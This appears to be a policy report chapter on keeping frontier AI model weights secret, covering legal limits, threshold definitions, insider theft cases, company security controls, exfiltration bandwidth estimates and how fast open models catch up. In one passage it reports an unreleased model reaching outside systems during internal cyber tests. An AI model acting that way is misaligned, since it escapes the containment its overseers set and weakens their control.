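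Mark and Scher think a scheme might not need all four safeguards if judges considered it neutral about the content of speech. The *Bernstein* judges were more cautious, reasoning that when officials have unlimited discretion, it is hard to tell whether they are being neutral.

If a court decided that a rule did target content, the government would have to show that the rule was narrow and served a compelling interest. Mark and Scher find some encouragement in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity to train designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that the groups were about to attack. By analogy, the government might restrict weights that would help terrorists make biological weapons before anyone had used them that way. Mark and Scher doubt that every court would accept more speculative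 fears, such as people losing control of AI.

### What Congress can hand to an agency

Congress could define secret weights entirely by statute, but it would struggle to keep the definition current. It could instead let an agency set the threshold for secrecy, provided the statute gave the agency an intelligible principle to follow. The agency would then have to justify its threshold with evidence, or a court could strike it down as arbitrary.

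Ordinary rulemaking would be too slow for this. According to Mark and Scher, the White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review a draft rule. The public usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the budget office can then take another 90 days to review the final version. Together, these steps can take seven or eight months, not counting the time to write the rule or answer the comments. To send the same questions to ten or more companies, the agency would need a separate approval, and the steps Mark and Scher list for that add up to nearly nine months.

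They want Congress to exempt an AI agency from these procedures. Military and foreign affairs rules are already exempt from public comment, as are urgent rules when an agency has good cause. But an agency that could change a secret threshold without public comment would have the kind of discretion that troubled the *Bernstein* judges. Changes that made the rule fast enough for AI would therefore make it harder to defend as a restriction on speech.

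### Compensation for the owner

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. None of the writers above works out whether a secrecy law would count as taking a company's weights. Mark and Scher only advise regulators to clarify what "entitlement" a developer has in a model and when it begins.

Two Supreme Court decisions suggest how a court might approach the question. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, a holding that would probably cover unpublished weights. In *Penn Central* (1978), it held that New York City did not owe the owner of Grand Central Terminal compensation for blocking an office tower above the station. When a rule limits the use of property without seizing it, courts consider the owner's economic loss, what the owner reasonably expected when investing,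 and the character of the government's action.

A law that only banned publishing model weights would barely affect most leading AI companies, because they already keep their weights secret and sell access to their models. Requiring security clearances for everyone who handles the weights would harm a company more, since it might lose engineers and overseas data centres. If the law also stopped ordinary customers from using a model, the company would lose nearly all its income from that model and would have a strong claim for compensation.

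The government has avoided this question before, when the Atomic Energy Commission's staff decided against a complete ban on sharing private centrifuge data. Claims over AI models could be far larger than the settlements for secret inventions, because leading models cost so much to train. Congress could reduce the legal risk by including compensation in the statute, but it would have to fund it.

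### Two definitions and four models

The practical difficulty is deciding which weights the law should cover. A drafter could define them by what the model can do or by how much computing power went into training it:

- **Capability:** "Secret weights are the weights of any model that can, without expert help, find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software."
- **Training compute:** "Secret weights are the weights of any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations."

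The second figure, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, is the threshold Biden's order used for reporting large models. The table applies both definitions to four imaginary models.

| Model | Capability definition | Compute definition |
|---|---|---|
| A company's closed model, trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and good at hacking | Included, but nobody knows this until after testing | Included before training ends |
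| A small university model, trained with 10²³ operations to find flaws so that programmers can fix them | Included, whatever its purpose | Missed |
| Published open weights, trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and poor at hacking when released | Excluded at first, but included if better software tools later let the model hack | Wrongly included, after thousands of people have downloaded it |
| A foreign model downloaded in the United States, good at hacking, with no published compute figure | Included, though anyone abroad can still get it | Unknown |

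The compute definition is easier to obey, because a company can estimate the number of operations before it starts training. But it measures the size of the project rather than the danger, so it includes a large model that is poor at hacking and misses a small one that specializes in it. Distillation makes capable small models easier to produce.

The threshold would also become less useful every year. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps halving about every eight months, an ability that required 10²⁶ operations when the law passed would need only an eighth as many two years later. Congress could lower the threshold regularly, but the law would then cover more and more harmless models.

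The capability definition focuses on the danger, but nobody can apply it by looking at the weights file. An engineer has to run the model and test it, and the tests may miss a capability because the testers did not prompt the model in the right way. Under this definition, the company's weights became legally secret at some unknown point during training, so its employees may have been sharing secret weights for weeks before the first test.

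The law would also have to specify how often a model must succeed for the word "can" to apply. Suppose a model succeeds in only 2 percent of its attempts to break into a program. If the attempts are independent, someone who runs it 50 times has about a 64 percent chance of at least one success. A law that required a high success rate would exclude this model, although a patient attacker could still use it. A very low threshold would cover many models that are mostly useless for hacking.

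Published and foreign models cause a different problem, because making a file secret in the United States does not remove it from computers elsewhere. An American who downloaded such a model could be breaking the law while a rival government used the same file freely. Congress could exempt weights that are already public, as export law generally does for published software, but that would reward a developer who published before testing.

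Tech Policy Press reports that some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, in retaliation for alleged distillation from American models. It also reports that Nvidia helped lead a campaign to defend open models. According to SiliconANGLE, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could sanction the Chinese laboratories. Unlike sanctions against a known company, a secrecy law would have to reach every American with a copy of the weights.

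The two definitions might work better together. Weights above the compute threshold could be secret until the developer or an agency tested the model, which would have to happen by a fixed deadline. Only the weights of models found to be dangerous would then stay secret. The Energy Department similarly presumes that new nuclear information is classified until officials review it. The deadline would also help the law survive a challenge as a prior restraint. The combined definition would still not cover the university's model, which falls below the threshold.

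### The case for automatic secrecy

If weights become secret only when an official classifies them, a developer can publish them first, and the official may not know the model exists. A law that applied automatically would require secrecy from the start, and the government could seek an injunction as soon as it learned of a planned release. Congress accepted similar reasoning in 1946, and the argument is stronger for weights because a rival with suitable chips could run them within days of publication.

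Automatic secrecy would still leave some delay if the law defined secret models by their capabilities, because the developer would have to discover that its model qualifies. A careless company that never tested its model could publish the weights in good faith, and prosecutors would have trouble proving that it knew they were secret. Only a definition that people can apply in advance, such as one based on training compute, would remove the delay in practice, but a compute-based definition would also cover many models that don't need to be secret.

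Mark and Scher also suggest that nuclear secrecy may have worked, at least indirectly. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and they know of no widely reported case of a terrorist group or other non-state actor having one. But the scarcity of fissile material probably explains more of this record than secrecy does, and they acknowledge that the physical barriers to developing AI are much lower. A secrecy law for weights would therefore have to do more to prevent proliferation than nuclear secrecy did.

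### The case against

A broad law could discourage harmless research before anyone was prosecuted. The *Bernstein* judges found ample evidence that some people working in cryptography had begun censoring themselves because they feared how officials would treat their next licence application. AI researchers would have more reason for caution, since they might not know whether the law covered a model until after they had shared it.

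Secrecy would also weaken outside scrutiny. Independent researchers could still test a secret model through a company's website, if the law did not restrict its answers, but they could not examine its weights or train a copy further to see how easily someone could remove its safeguards. An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August stresses that anyone can inspect and modify an open-weight model. Microsoft has a commercial interest in such models because it sells the computing power to run them, but the point about inspection does not depend on that interest.

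Amodei has called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". According to SiliconANGLE, he wants safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed, and says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights. Testing would give officials much of the information they need to stop a dangerous release, and it would leave other models open to inspection.

The law would also affect the people who build the models, because American security clearances normally require citizenship and many AI researchers are foreign. The June 2026 export order shut out Anthropic's foreign employees only briefly, but a secrecy statute could exclude foreign researchers permanently. Congress could allow special licences for them, as long as officials could investigate their backgrounds abroad. Researchers without a licence would probably look for work elsewhere, perhaps at a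 foreign competitor, and would take what they remembered of the company's training methods with them.

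## Insiders and compartmentalization at AI companies, 2023 to 2026

In the best-documented theft from an AI company, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took plans for the machines that train AI models. None of the charges against him concerned a model's weights. His theft resembles A. Q. Khan's theft of centrifuge technology, which is used to produce weapons material, more than Klaus Fuchs's theft of bomb designs.

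### Linwei Ding's uploads

Google hired Ding in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* puts the total at more than 2,000 pages. The pages described Google's AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and a custom network card.

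During the same period, Ding was working with two Chinese companies without telling Google. Rongshu offered him the post of chief technology officer, and he founded Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document in which Zhisuan promised to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. While Ding was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used Ding's Google badge to make it look as though he was at the office.

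Ding downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. The Justice Department's announcement gives no date for when Google discovered the theft, but he still had his job and the files about 19 months after the first upload, which suggests Google was slow to notice. Traffic to Google's own cloud service may have looked like ordinary work.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria overturned all the espionage counts in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. Prosecutors had faced a similar problem with Wen Ho Lee, because it was much easier to prove that he had copied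 files than to prove why.

On 1 September Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort", although his August ruling had called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding also had to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's (2026) *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. He is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

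### Later cases

In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had left for OpenAI. xAI alleged that he copied trade secrets from his work laptop to personal storage on the day he received millions of dollars in company stock, and resigned three days later. CCN's *Elon Musk* describes a temporary order that barred Li from any generative AI work at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer had the files.

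xAI sued OpenAI as well that September, claiming that former employees had brought it confidential information, including source code for the Grok chatbot. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case for good on 15 June 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* explains that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, or that he had revealed any in a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. The ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct and did not decide whether Li had copied the files.

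In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* (Atkins, 2026) reports the allegation that he concealed it in toilet paper behind a television. OpenAI found the device about two days after it was installed and found no sign that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data, according to The AZB's *FBI Arrests Former OpenAI Engineer Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device*. Citing a court filing, Constantin (2026) reports his travel plans in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*. A court has kept him in custody, and he has not stood trial.

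The same month, OpenAI alleged that another former employee had sent more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts before returning to Apple. Apple denies this and says its own review found no supporting evidence, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Claims Ex-Employee Sent 100+ Secret Device Files to Personal Accounts* (2026).

| Case | What the person took or sought | Time before discovery | Outcome by late 2026 |
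|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Designs for AI chips and supercomputers | Apparently more than a year | Convicted of trade secret theft, appealing |
| Li, xAI | Trade secrets, allegedly | Unclear; xAI sued the month he moved to OpenAI | Temporary restraining order in 2025; xAI's separate suit against OpenAI dismissed |
| Former OpenAI engineer | Executives' conversations, allegedly | About two days | Charged and in custody |
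| Former OpenAI employee who returned to Apple | Files on an unreleased device, allegedly | Unclear | Disputed |

As of December 2026, no company or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights. RAND had counted one or two irreversible leaks of leading models by 2024, but someone who received a copy legitimately can also leak it. The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a company might not notice a theft or might prefer not to announce it.

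These cases also suggest different motives from those of the Los Alamos spies, most of whom acted for political reasons. Ding wanted to build a business, and Li had a new job. Checks on outside companies and sudden departures might therefore catch people whom a search for political sympathies would miss. But this is a small sample of people who were caught or accused, and an insider working for an intelligence service would probably be more careful. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect some ideological insiders, who might release weights because they believe that everyone should have the technology or even that AI systems should be free.

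### Approval by two people, tents and vetting

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic announced more than 100 new security controls with its Claude Opus 4 model (Crouse 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). An employee who needs access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. The National Security Agency adopted a similar rule for sensitive data after Edward Snowden leaked its secrets (Tschirhart and Stockton). Under such a rule, Lee, who copied his files alone, would have needed to deceive or recruit a colleague.

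The company also introduced "preliminary" limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. It said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. At the time, 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or related roles.

Anthropic designed this standard to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and "basic insiders", but not sophisticated insiders, insiders working for a state or targeted attacks by states. Its policy at the time apparently defined a sophisticated insider as any employee who had or could request access to systems that process weights. The standard therefore wasn't designed to stop the people best placed to steal the weights, although the company promised more work on protecting against them.

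OpenAI's measures were closer to wartime compartmentalization. *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (SiliconANGLE, July 2025) relayed a Financial Times report, based on unnamed people close to the company, about a practice called "tenting". Only people admitted to a project could see its code and data or discuss it. OpenAI had already used tenting for its o1 model in 2024.

The same report described stricter staff vetting, fingerprint scans for sensitive areas, and internal systems that blocked unapproved internet connections. OpenAI reportedly sped up these changes after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, allegedly trained partly on ChatGPT's outputs. Compartmentalizing information among staff would not have prevented this kind of training, known as distillation, because it requires only a model's outputs.

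In August 2026 OpenAI tightened network access and permissions again, this time because an unreleased model had reached outside systems during internal cyber tests. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the changes. AI companies therefore need limits on outgoing data to stop human thieves and also to contain their own models, a problem the weapons laboratories of the 1990s did not have.

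### How long a two-terabyte copy takes

A model with one trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Dividing that by the connection speed gives the shortest possible transfer time. The table compares the file with 2,000 pages of plain text at 3,000 bytes a page, roughly the length of what Ding took.

| Limit on outgoing data | Weights, two terabytes | Text, six megabytes |
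|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 0.05 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 0.5 seconds |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 5 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 48 seconds |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5.1 years | 8 minutes |

At one megabit per second, a thief would have copied about a sixth of the file after a month, and the model could not run without the rest. Checking the traffic every month could therefore stop the theft, but only if someone did it, and apparently nobody checked the logs of Lee's transfers for years.

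A thief could also shrink the file by storing each weight in half a byte. This usually reduces the model's quality somewhat but cuts the transfer time at one megabit per second to 46 days.

A company that sells access to its model can't easily set a low limit on outgoing data, because it has to send responses to customers. A service that sends out a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, needs 32 megabits per second for the text alone. At that speed, a two-terabyte file could be sent in less than six days. A thief who could disguise stolen data as 1 percent of the traffic would need about 19 months, roughly the time between Ding's first upload and his resignation. The company therefore has to control what each server sends and where it sends it, as well as the total amount.

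A network limit does not stop someone from carrying data out on a portable drive, which can hold two terabytes and fit in a pocket. It also does not protect algorithmic secrets. An engineer who remembers which change to a training method worked can explain it to a new employer without sending any data. If the engineer writes the method down, the few pages would cross even the slowest connection in the table in about a second.

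Hendrycks and colleagues write that officials in a rival country could also press a visiting researcher to reveal confidential ideas before letting the person leave. They think a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or in the workplace messaging service Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies, because staff discuss their methods on both.

### Who needs the weights

Most AI company employees do not need to read a model's weights to do their jobs. Sella Nevo of RAND told Tschirhart and Stockton that even the strictest of RAND's five security levels would isolate only small groups working directly on the most advanced models. Compartmentalization therefore suits model weights better than it suited bomb design, which required designers to exchange measurements and drawings constantly.

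Training methods are harder to compartmentalize than weights. The people who plan a large training run have to know how the data, architecture and chips work together, much as the theorists at Los Alamos had to combine results from several divisions. A spy like Klaus Fuchs at an AI company would more likely be one of these planners than someone who guards the weights. Companies do not appear to publish how many employees have access to the weights or to the methods.

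AI assistants may also weaken the compartments. According to the FBI's complaint, the engineer accused of hiding the recorder had used an AI agent for about a month to learn about meeting-room calendars and capabilities. An assistant that can search a whole company could collect fragments from many teams for one employee, as Moscow collected them from separate spies. To prevent this, the assistant would have to follow the same need-to-know rules as the employee using it.

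### What a nationality rule would cost

A nationality rule could exclude much of the workforce that builds these models. Hendrycks and colleagues write that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, though they do not cite a count. They add that many others would struggle to get a security clearance. Tschirhart and Stockton report that, by some measures, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come originally from China. That figure includes people who have since become American citizens, so it does not show how many would lose access under a citizenship rule.

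Even at 10%, the bottom of the double-digit range, a ban on Chinese nationals would remove 100 of a company's 1,000 researchers. A rule that admitted only American citizens would remove more. Hendrycks and colleagues expect mass removals to send this talent abroad, so a rule meant to protect weights could spread algorithmic secrets.

The rule might also miss the people it was meant to stop. The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models restricted foreigners' access but did not treat lawful permanent residents as foreigners. Ding had become a permanent resident in 2021, the year before his first upload, and the OpenAI engineer charged in October had been one since 2020, so the order would have let both keep their access. A citizenship requirement would have excluded them, but it would not have excluded Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who were American citizens when they spied at Los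 Alamos.

Individual vetting is more precise but slow. A standard government background check can take months or years, and competitors can hire a good researcher in the meantime. Hendrycks and colleagues say that American law also limits how thoroughly companies can check applicants, because of concerns about discrimination, and they suggest changing it. They consider security against a rival superpower implausible, so they would still settle for defences against terrorists and ideological insiders. The history of Los Alamos after the Wen Ho Lee case is a reason to apply any new checks to everyone with the same access, whatever their origin.

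### Compartments and safety research

OpenAI's tents reportedly slowed development and made it harder for teams to work together. One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing", but said the company later began giving more people access to the particular projects they needed. This is one unnamed person's account, and nobody has published a measure of the lost time.

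Compartmentalization would probably hurt safety research more than most other work. Someone testing whether a model deceives its users may need to know what its training rewarded, and someone studying how it works internally needs access to the weights. Researchers who couldn't see what the training team knew might test for the wrong failure. Wartime compartmentalization may have similarly kept staff at Y-12 from learning of a safety risk.

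Secrecy rules can also discourage people from raising concerns. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three researchers after investigating alleged breaches of its policies on sensitive information. The AZB reports that the researchers disputed the circumstances and worried that the dismissals would make it harder for employees to discuss safety. Without the investigation's findings, outsiders cannot judge whether the company was punishing leaks, criticism or both.

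A company could reduce this conflict by restricting copying of the weights more tightly than access to them. Safety researchers could run experiments on the full weights inside a secure system that prevents them from taking the weights out, and discuss the results with the people who trained the model. This would resemble Oppenheimer's arrangement at Los Alamos. It would help protect the weights, but a disloyal researcher could still leave with knowledge of the methods.

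## How long could the secrecy of model weights last?

The secrecy of a model's weights can end in three ways. Someone can steal the file, a rival can train an equally capable model, or a developer can publish weights that do the same things. In 2026, models with published weights trailed the leading closed models by roughly four to seven months, so a company whose weights were never stolen could still expect only a short lead.

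### Theft, independent work and publication

A theft reveals the weights only to the thief, and the owner may never find out. Weights are safer if few servers hold them and no employee can copy them alone. Keeping copies in many data centres to serve customers makes them less safe. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a company could also announce that it had hidden backdoors in its weights, so anyone relying on a stolen copy might be open to attack. The announcement might deter some thieves even if it were a bluff.

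A rival that trains its own model ends up with different weights, but the first company still loses its advantage. Rivals catch up faster if they have good engineers, plenty of chips and access to published methods, and if they know that what they are attempting is possible. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, counts the bomb's feasibility among the most important wartime secrets, because governments were reluctant to pay for a project that might fail. Hiroshima removed that doubt for the Soviet Union. An AI company that launches a new model likewise shows its rivals what is possible, however well it guards the weights.

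Publishing a model's weights ends their secrecy for everyone, and the developer can't reverse it. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that users can remove a published model's safeguards, pass on copies and run it where nobody monitors them. A well-known model can have thousands of users within days, whereas scientific publications sometimes took longer to have an effect. According to Ord, Soviet scientists noticed the 1940 American letter on neptunium only three years later, when their spies' reports had drawn attention to plutonium.

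A developer that publishes its weights may also be in another country. Lawfare reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of its GLM-5.2 model the day after American officials restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and advertised it as available across borders. The American and Chinese governments may now both slow such releases. In July, Uren wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models.

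### How far open models trail closed ones

Open-weight models are the best public evidence of how quickly rivals catch up, because anyone can test them. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its analysts took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the leading model was not significantly better than it. The gap averaged four months, compared with Epoch AI's earlier estimate of three.

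The test for catching up was generous. The analysts recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When they required a strictly higher score, the average gap rose to six months. Epoch AI also warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones.

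AISI's July 2026 study covered only cyber skills. Its testers gave models 70 short tasks, the easiest suited to someone with a technical background and the hardest to a security expert with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models released four months before it. The testers also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which they estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in the attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released nearly seven months earlier.

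The simulated network had no defenders, and AISI treats this result as weaker evidence than the results from the short tasks. Its testers also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. But GLM-5.2 matched only the closed models of February 2026 or earlier. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest advances in cyber ability that AISI had ever measured, and AISI could not predict how soon open models would match them.

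| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter test |
| AISI, models released January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |

Later results suggest the cyber gap has not kept shrinking. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model so far but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months on a separate cyber index, where Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was the leading open model.

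Individual models vary widely around these averages. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* used a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks and found that Meta's open Llama 3 405B took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1 followed OpenAI's first reasoning model after only four months, though it did not fully catch up. So a company can't count on any particular model staying ahead for the average time.

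### Distillation of American models

Keeping weights secret does not prevent distillation, which needs only a model's answers. Some American officials have suggested retaliating against Chinese open models for alleged distillation. Uren thought the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology.

Much of the public case that Chinese companies have distilled American models rests on accusations by American companies and officials, who have an interest in limiting Chinese competition. The accusations are also hard for outsiders to check, since a distilled model has its own weights and the answers it was trained on may never become public. Even proof of distillation would not show how many months the rival had saved.

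The Decoder suggests distillation may help explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind on cyber exploits. One possible reason is that American models refuse many requests to write exploits, so their answers contain few examples for a rival to copy. If so, safeguards against misuse also slow imitation of the most dangerous skills. But the gap may instead exist because Moonshot had fewer chips or put less effort into cyber training.

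The measured lag already includes whatever help rivals get from distillation and published research. A company that detected mass copying of its answers and kept its methods secret might therefore stay ahead for longer than four months. It could prevent outsiders from distilling a model by never selling access to it, but it would give up the income.

### Unreleased models

Epoch AI and AISI measure the lag between releases, which may differ from the lag between the developers' actual abilities. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January, uses it internally, and releases it in April. An open-weight model matches it in August. The measured lag is four months, but the rival took seven months to reach what the company could already do in January. By August the company may have an even better model that outsiders have never tested.

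Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimate could be too low, because leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. The estimate could also be too high, because a Chinese company may finish a model weeks before publishing it, and a government laboratory that publishes nothing would not appear in the figures. The public lag is therefore a reasonable guide to when criminals might get an ability, but a much poorer guide to how far the United States is ahead of a rival government.

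### What four months of secrecy would protect

Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 January and a rival, without stealing anything, would match it on 1 May. The rival gains four months if it steals the weights on 1 January, but one month if it steals them on 1 April. If the theft is equally likely at any time between 1 January and 1 May, the average gain is two months. Even perfect security for this model would protect at most four months of the company's lead.

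An export letter can take effect within hours, but clearances and new rules are slower. A background check can easily take longer than the four months. Mark and Scher's figures imply that a new rule takes seven or eight months, so one that officials proposed on 1 January might take effect in August or September, well after the rival had caught up.

The comparison most weakens any plan to decide case by case which models to protect. A clearance or a standing rule remains useful for later models. If the company keeps improving its models, good security also protects each new lead, although the lead may never exceed four months.

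A short delay can be valuable because it gives defenders what AISI calls "preparation time". They can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. If a software maker needs one month to fix a flaw and its customers need two more to install the update, the delay must last at least three months. Some hospitals and factories run equipment they rarely update and would need much longer.

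Attacks may also become cheaper when the delay ends. AISI estimated that a full run of its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. A run with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19, although that model made less progress.

A dangerous model also stays dangerous after better ones appear. Software that could break into a hospital's network in January can still do so in December if nobody has fixed the network's weaknesses. The danger from a company's weights lasts until defences improve, even if a rival has already caught up and ended the company's commercial lead.

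However, once a rival publishes an equivalent model, guarding those weights no longer keeps the model's abilities from anyone. If the first rival to catch up is instead a government that keeps its model secret, criminals still lack those abilities, and the original company's security could matter for years. The least careful developer with a comparable model may therefore affect how long secrecy remains useful more than the most careful developer does.

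### Computing power as the counterpart of fissile material

A stolen bomb design was of little use without uranium or plutonium, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope that control of advanced chips can limit AI in a similar way. They cite studies that found a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power used to train models and their scores on standard benchmarks. Only a few companies can make the chips, which gives governments a place to intervene. Hendrycks and colleagues propose licences that record each sale and transfer, inspections of data centres, and chips that calculate their location from signal delays and shut down in the wrong country.

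These controls could seriously hinder a rival that wants to train its own model, since training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips. They would do much less against someone who already has the weights. A model with one trillion weights performs about two trillion operations per token, or roughly two per weight. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each run of its simulated attack, which at that rate would take 2 × 10²⁰ operations. Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about 330,000 times as many. Many models use only some of their weights for each token, which would make the difference larger.

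The thief would also need enough memory to hold the model. A two-terabyte file would fill 25 Nvidia H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each, and a compressed copy would need fewer. A well-funded criminal group could plausibly rent that many. In this respect, stealing weights is more like stealing enriched uranium than a bomb design, because the owner has already done the most expensive part of the work.

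The number of chips a thief has still limits what they can do with the weights. Twenty-five chips might support a hacking campaign, but a government that wanted many thousands of copies doing research at once would need large data centres. Chip controls could restrict the scale of that research without preventing smaller attacks.

The amount of computing power a rival needs is also falling, whereas bomb designers have had no comparable way to do without fissile material. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about one-eleventh of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-5. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Tuning to public benchmarks may have inflated Kimi's score, but the comparison fits the longer decline in the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance.

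Hatz describes two further limits that Sastry and colleagues identified in their work on computing power. Chips aren't radioactive, so hidden chips would be harder to detect than nuclear material. Releasing trained weights also has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but thinks export controls can still help if officials apply them at the right points.

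### Ord's argument from Soviet espionage

Ord used the Soviet spies' success to criticize a proposal for making AI safe. The proposal was to concentrate on building more powerful AI first, then work on safety and control just before it reached strong general intelligence. That would require a lead long enough to do the safety work before a rival overtook the project. Ord argued that secrecy was unlikely to provide one:

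- Soviet intelligence obtained key ideas from the British and American projects roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough.
- An AI project with security as strong as that of Los Alamos would probably leak its ideas at a similar rate.
- Rival teams would then be only just behind, leaving almost no time for safety work.
- Researchers therefore need to work on safety while they are developing the technology.

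The shortest of these delays matches that of the MAUD report, a summary of which reached Moscow about two months after Britain completed the report. Ord expects secrets to be even harder to keep in peacetime or in a company. He accepts that the Soviet Union had unusual advantages, including an established spy network and many communist sympathizers, but thinks a belief in open technology could motivate leaks from AI projects as communist sympathy did then.

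The nuclear record supports the first step of this argument better than the third. The ideas leaked quickly, but the Soviet Union still took years to catch up because it had to mine uranium and build factories. A rival that steals an AI training method may need only months to use it, and one that steals weights may need only days if it has suitable chips. Ord's conclusion is therefore stronger for AI than for the bomb, the case he drew it from.

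Leopold Aschenbrenner takes the opposite view of a lead's value. In his essay *Situational Awareness*, he calls a healthy American lead "the necessary buffer that gives us margin" to make AI safe, and he wants companies to improve their security urgently. He takes the threat of spying seriously, noting that states have even penetrated an atomic weapons programme whose computers had no outside connection. He and Ord differ mainly on whether an AI project could keep its secrets much better than Los Alamos did. But if rivals can catch up in months without stealing anything, Ord's advice to start safety work early is sensible even for a company with perfect security.

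Hendrycks and colleagues would settle for keeping weights from terrorists and ideological insiders. They rely on deterrence between superpowers, since each could sabotage the other's most threatening AI projects. They think publishing weights that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction is a far greater threat than theft by a superpower, and they propose an international ban on releasing models with the skills of an expert virologist.

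The plan proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues has a weakness, because a superpower that steals weights must then guard them too. A second copy gives terrorists and leakers another target, in a country where the original developer has no influence over security. Hendrycks and colleagues expect restrictions on dangerous AI to give governments time to make society more resilient, and do not present secrecy as permanent.

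### The 2025 review of nuclear analogies

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history in 2025 and found disagreement about secrecy. Grace and Ord doubted how well secrecy had worked, while Zaidi and Dafoe argued that it can damage decision-making inside organizations and the trust governments need to cooperate.

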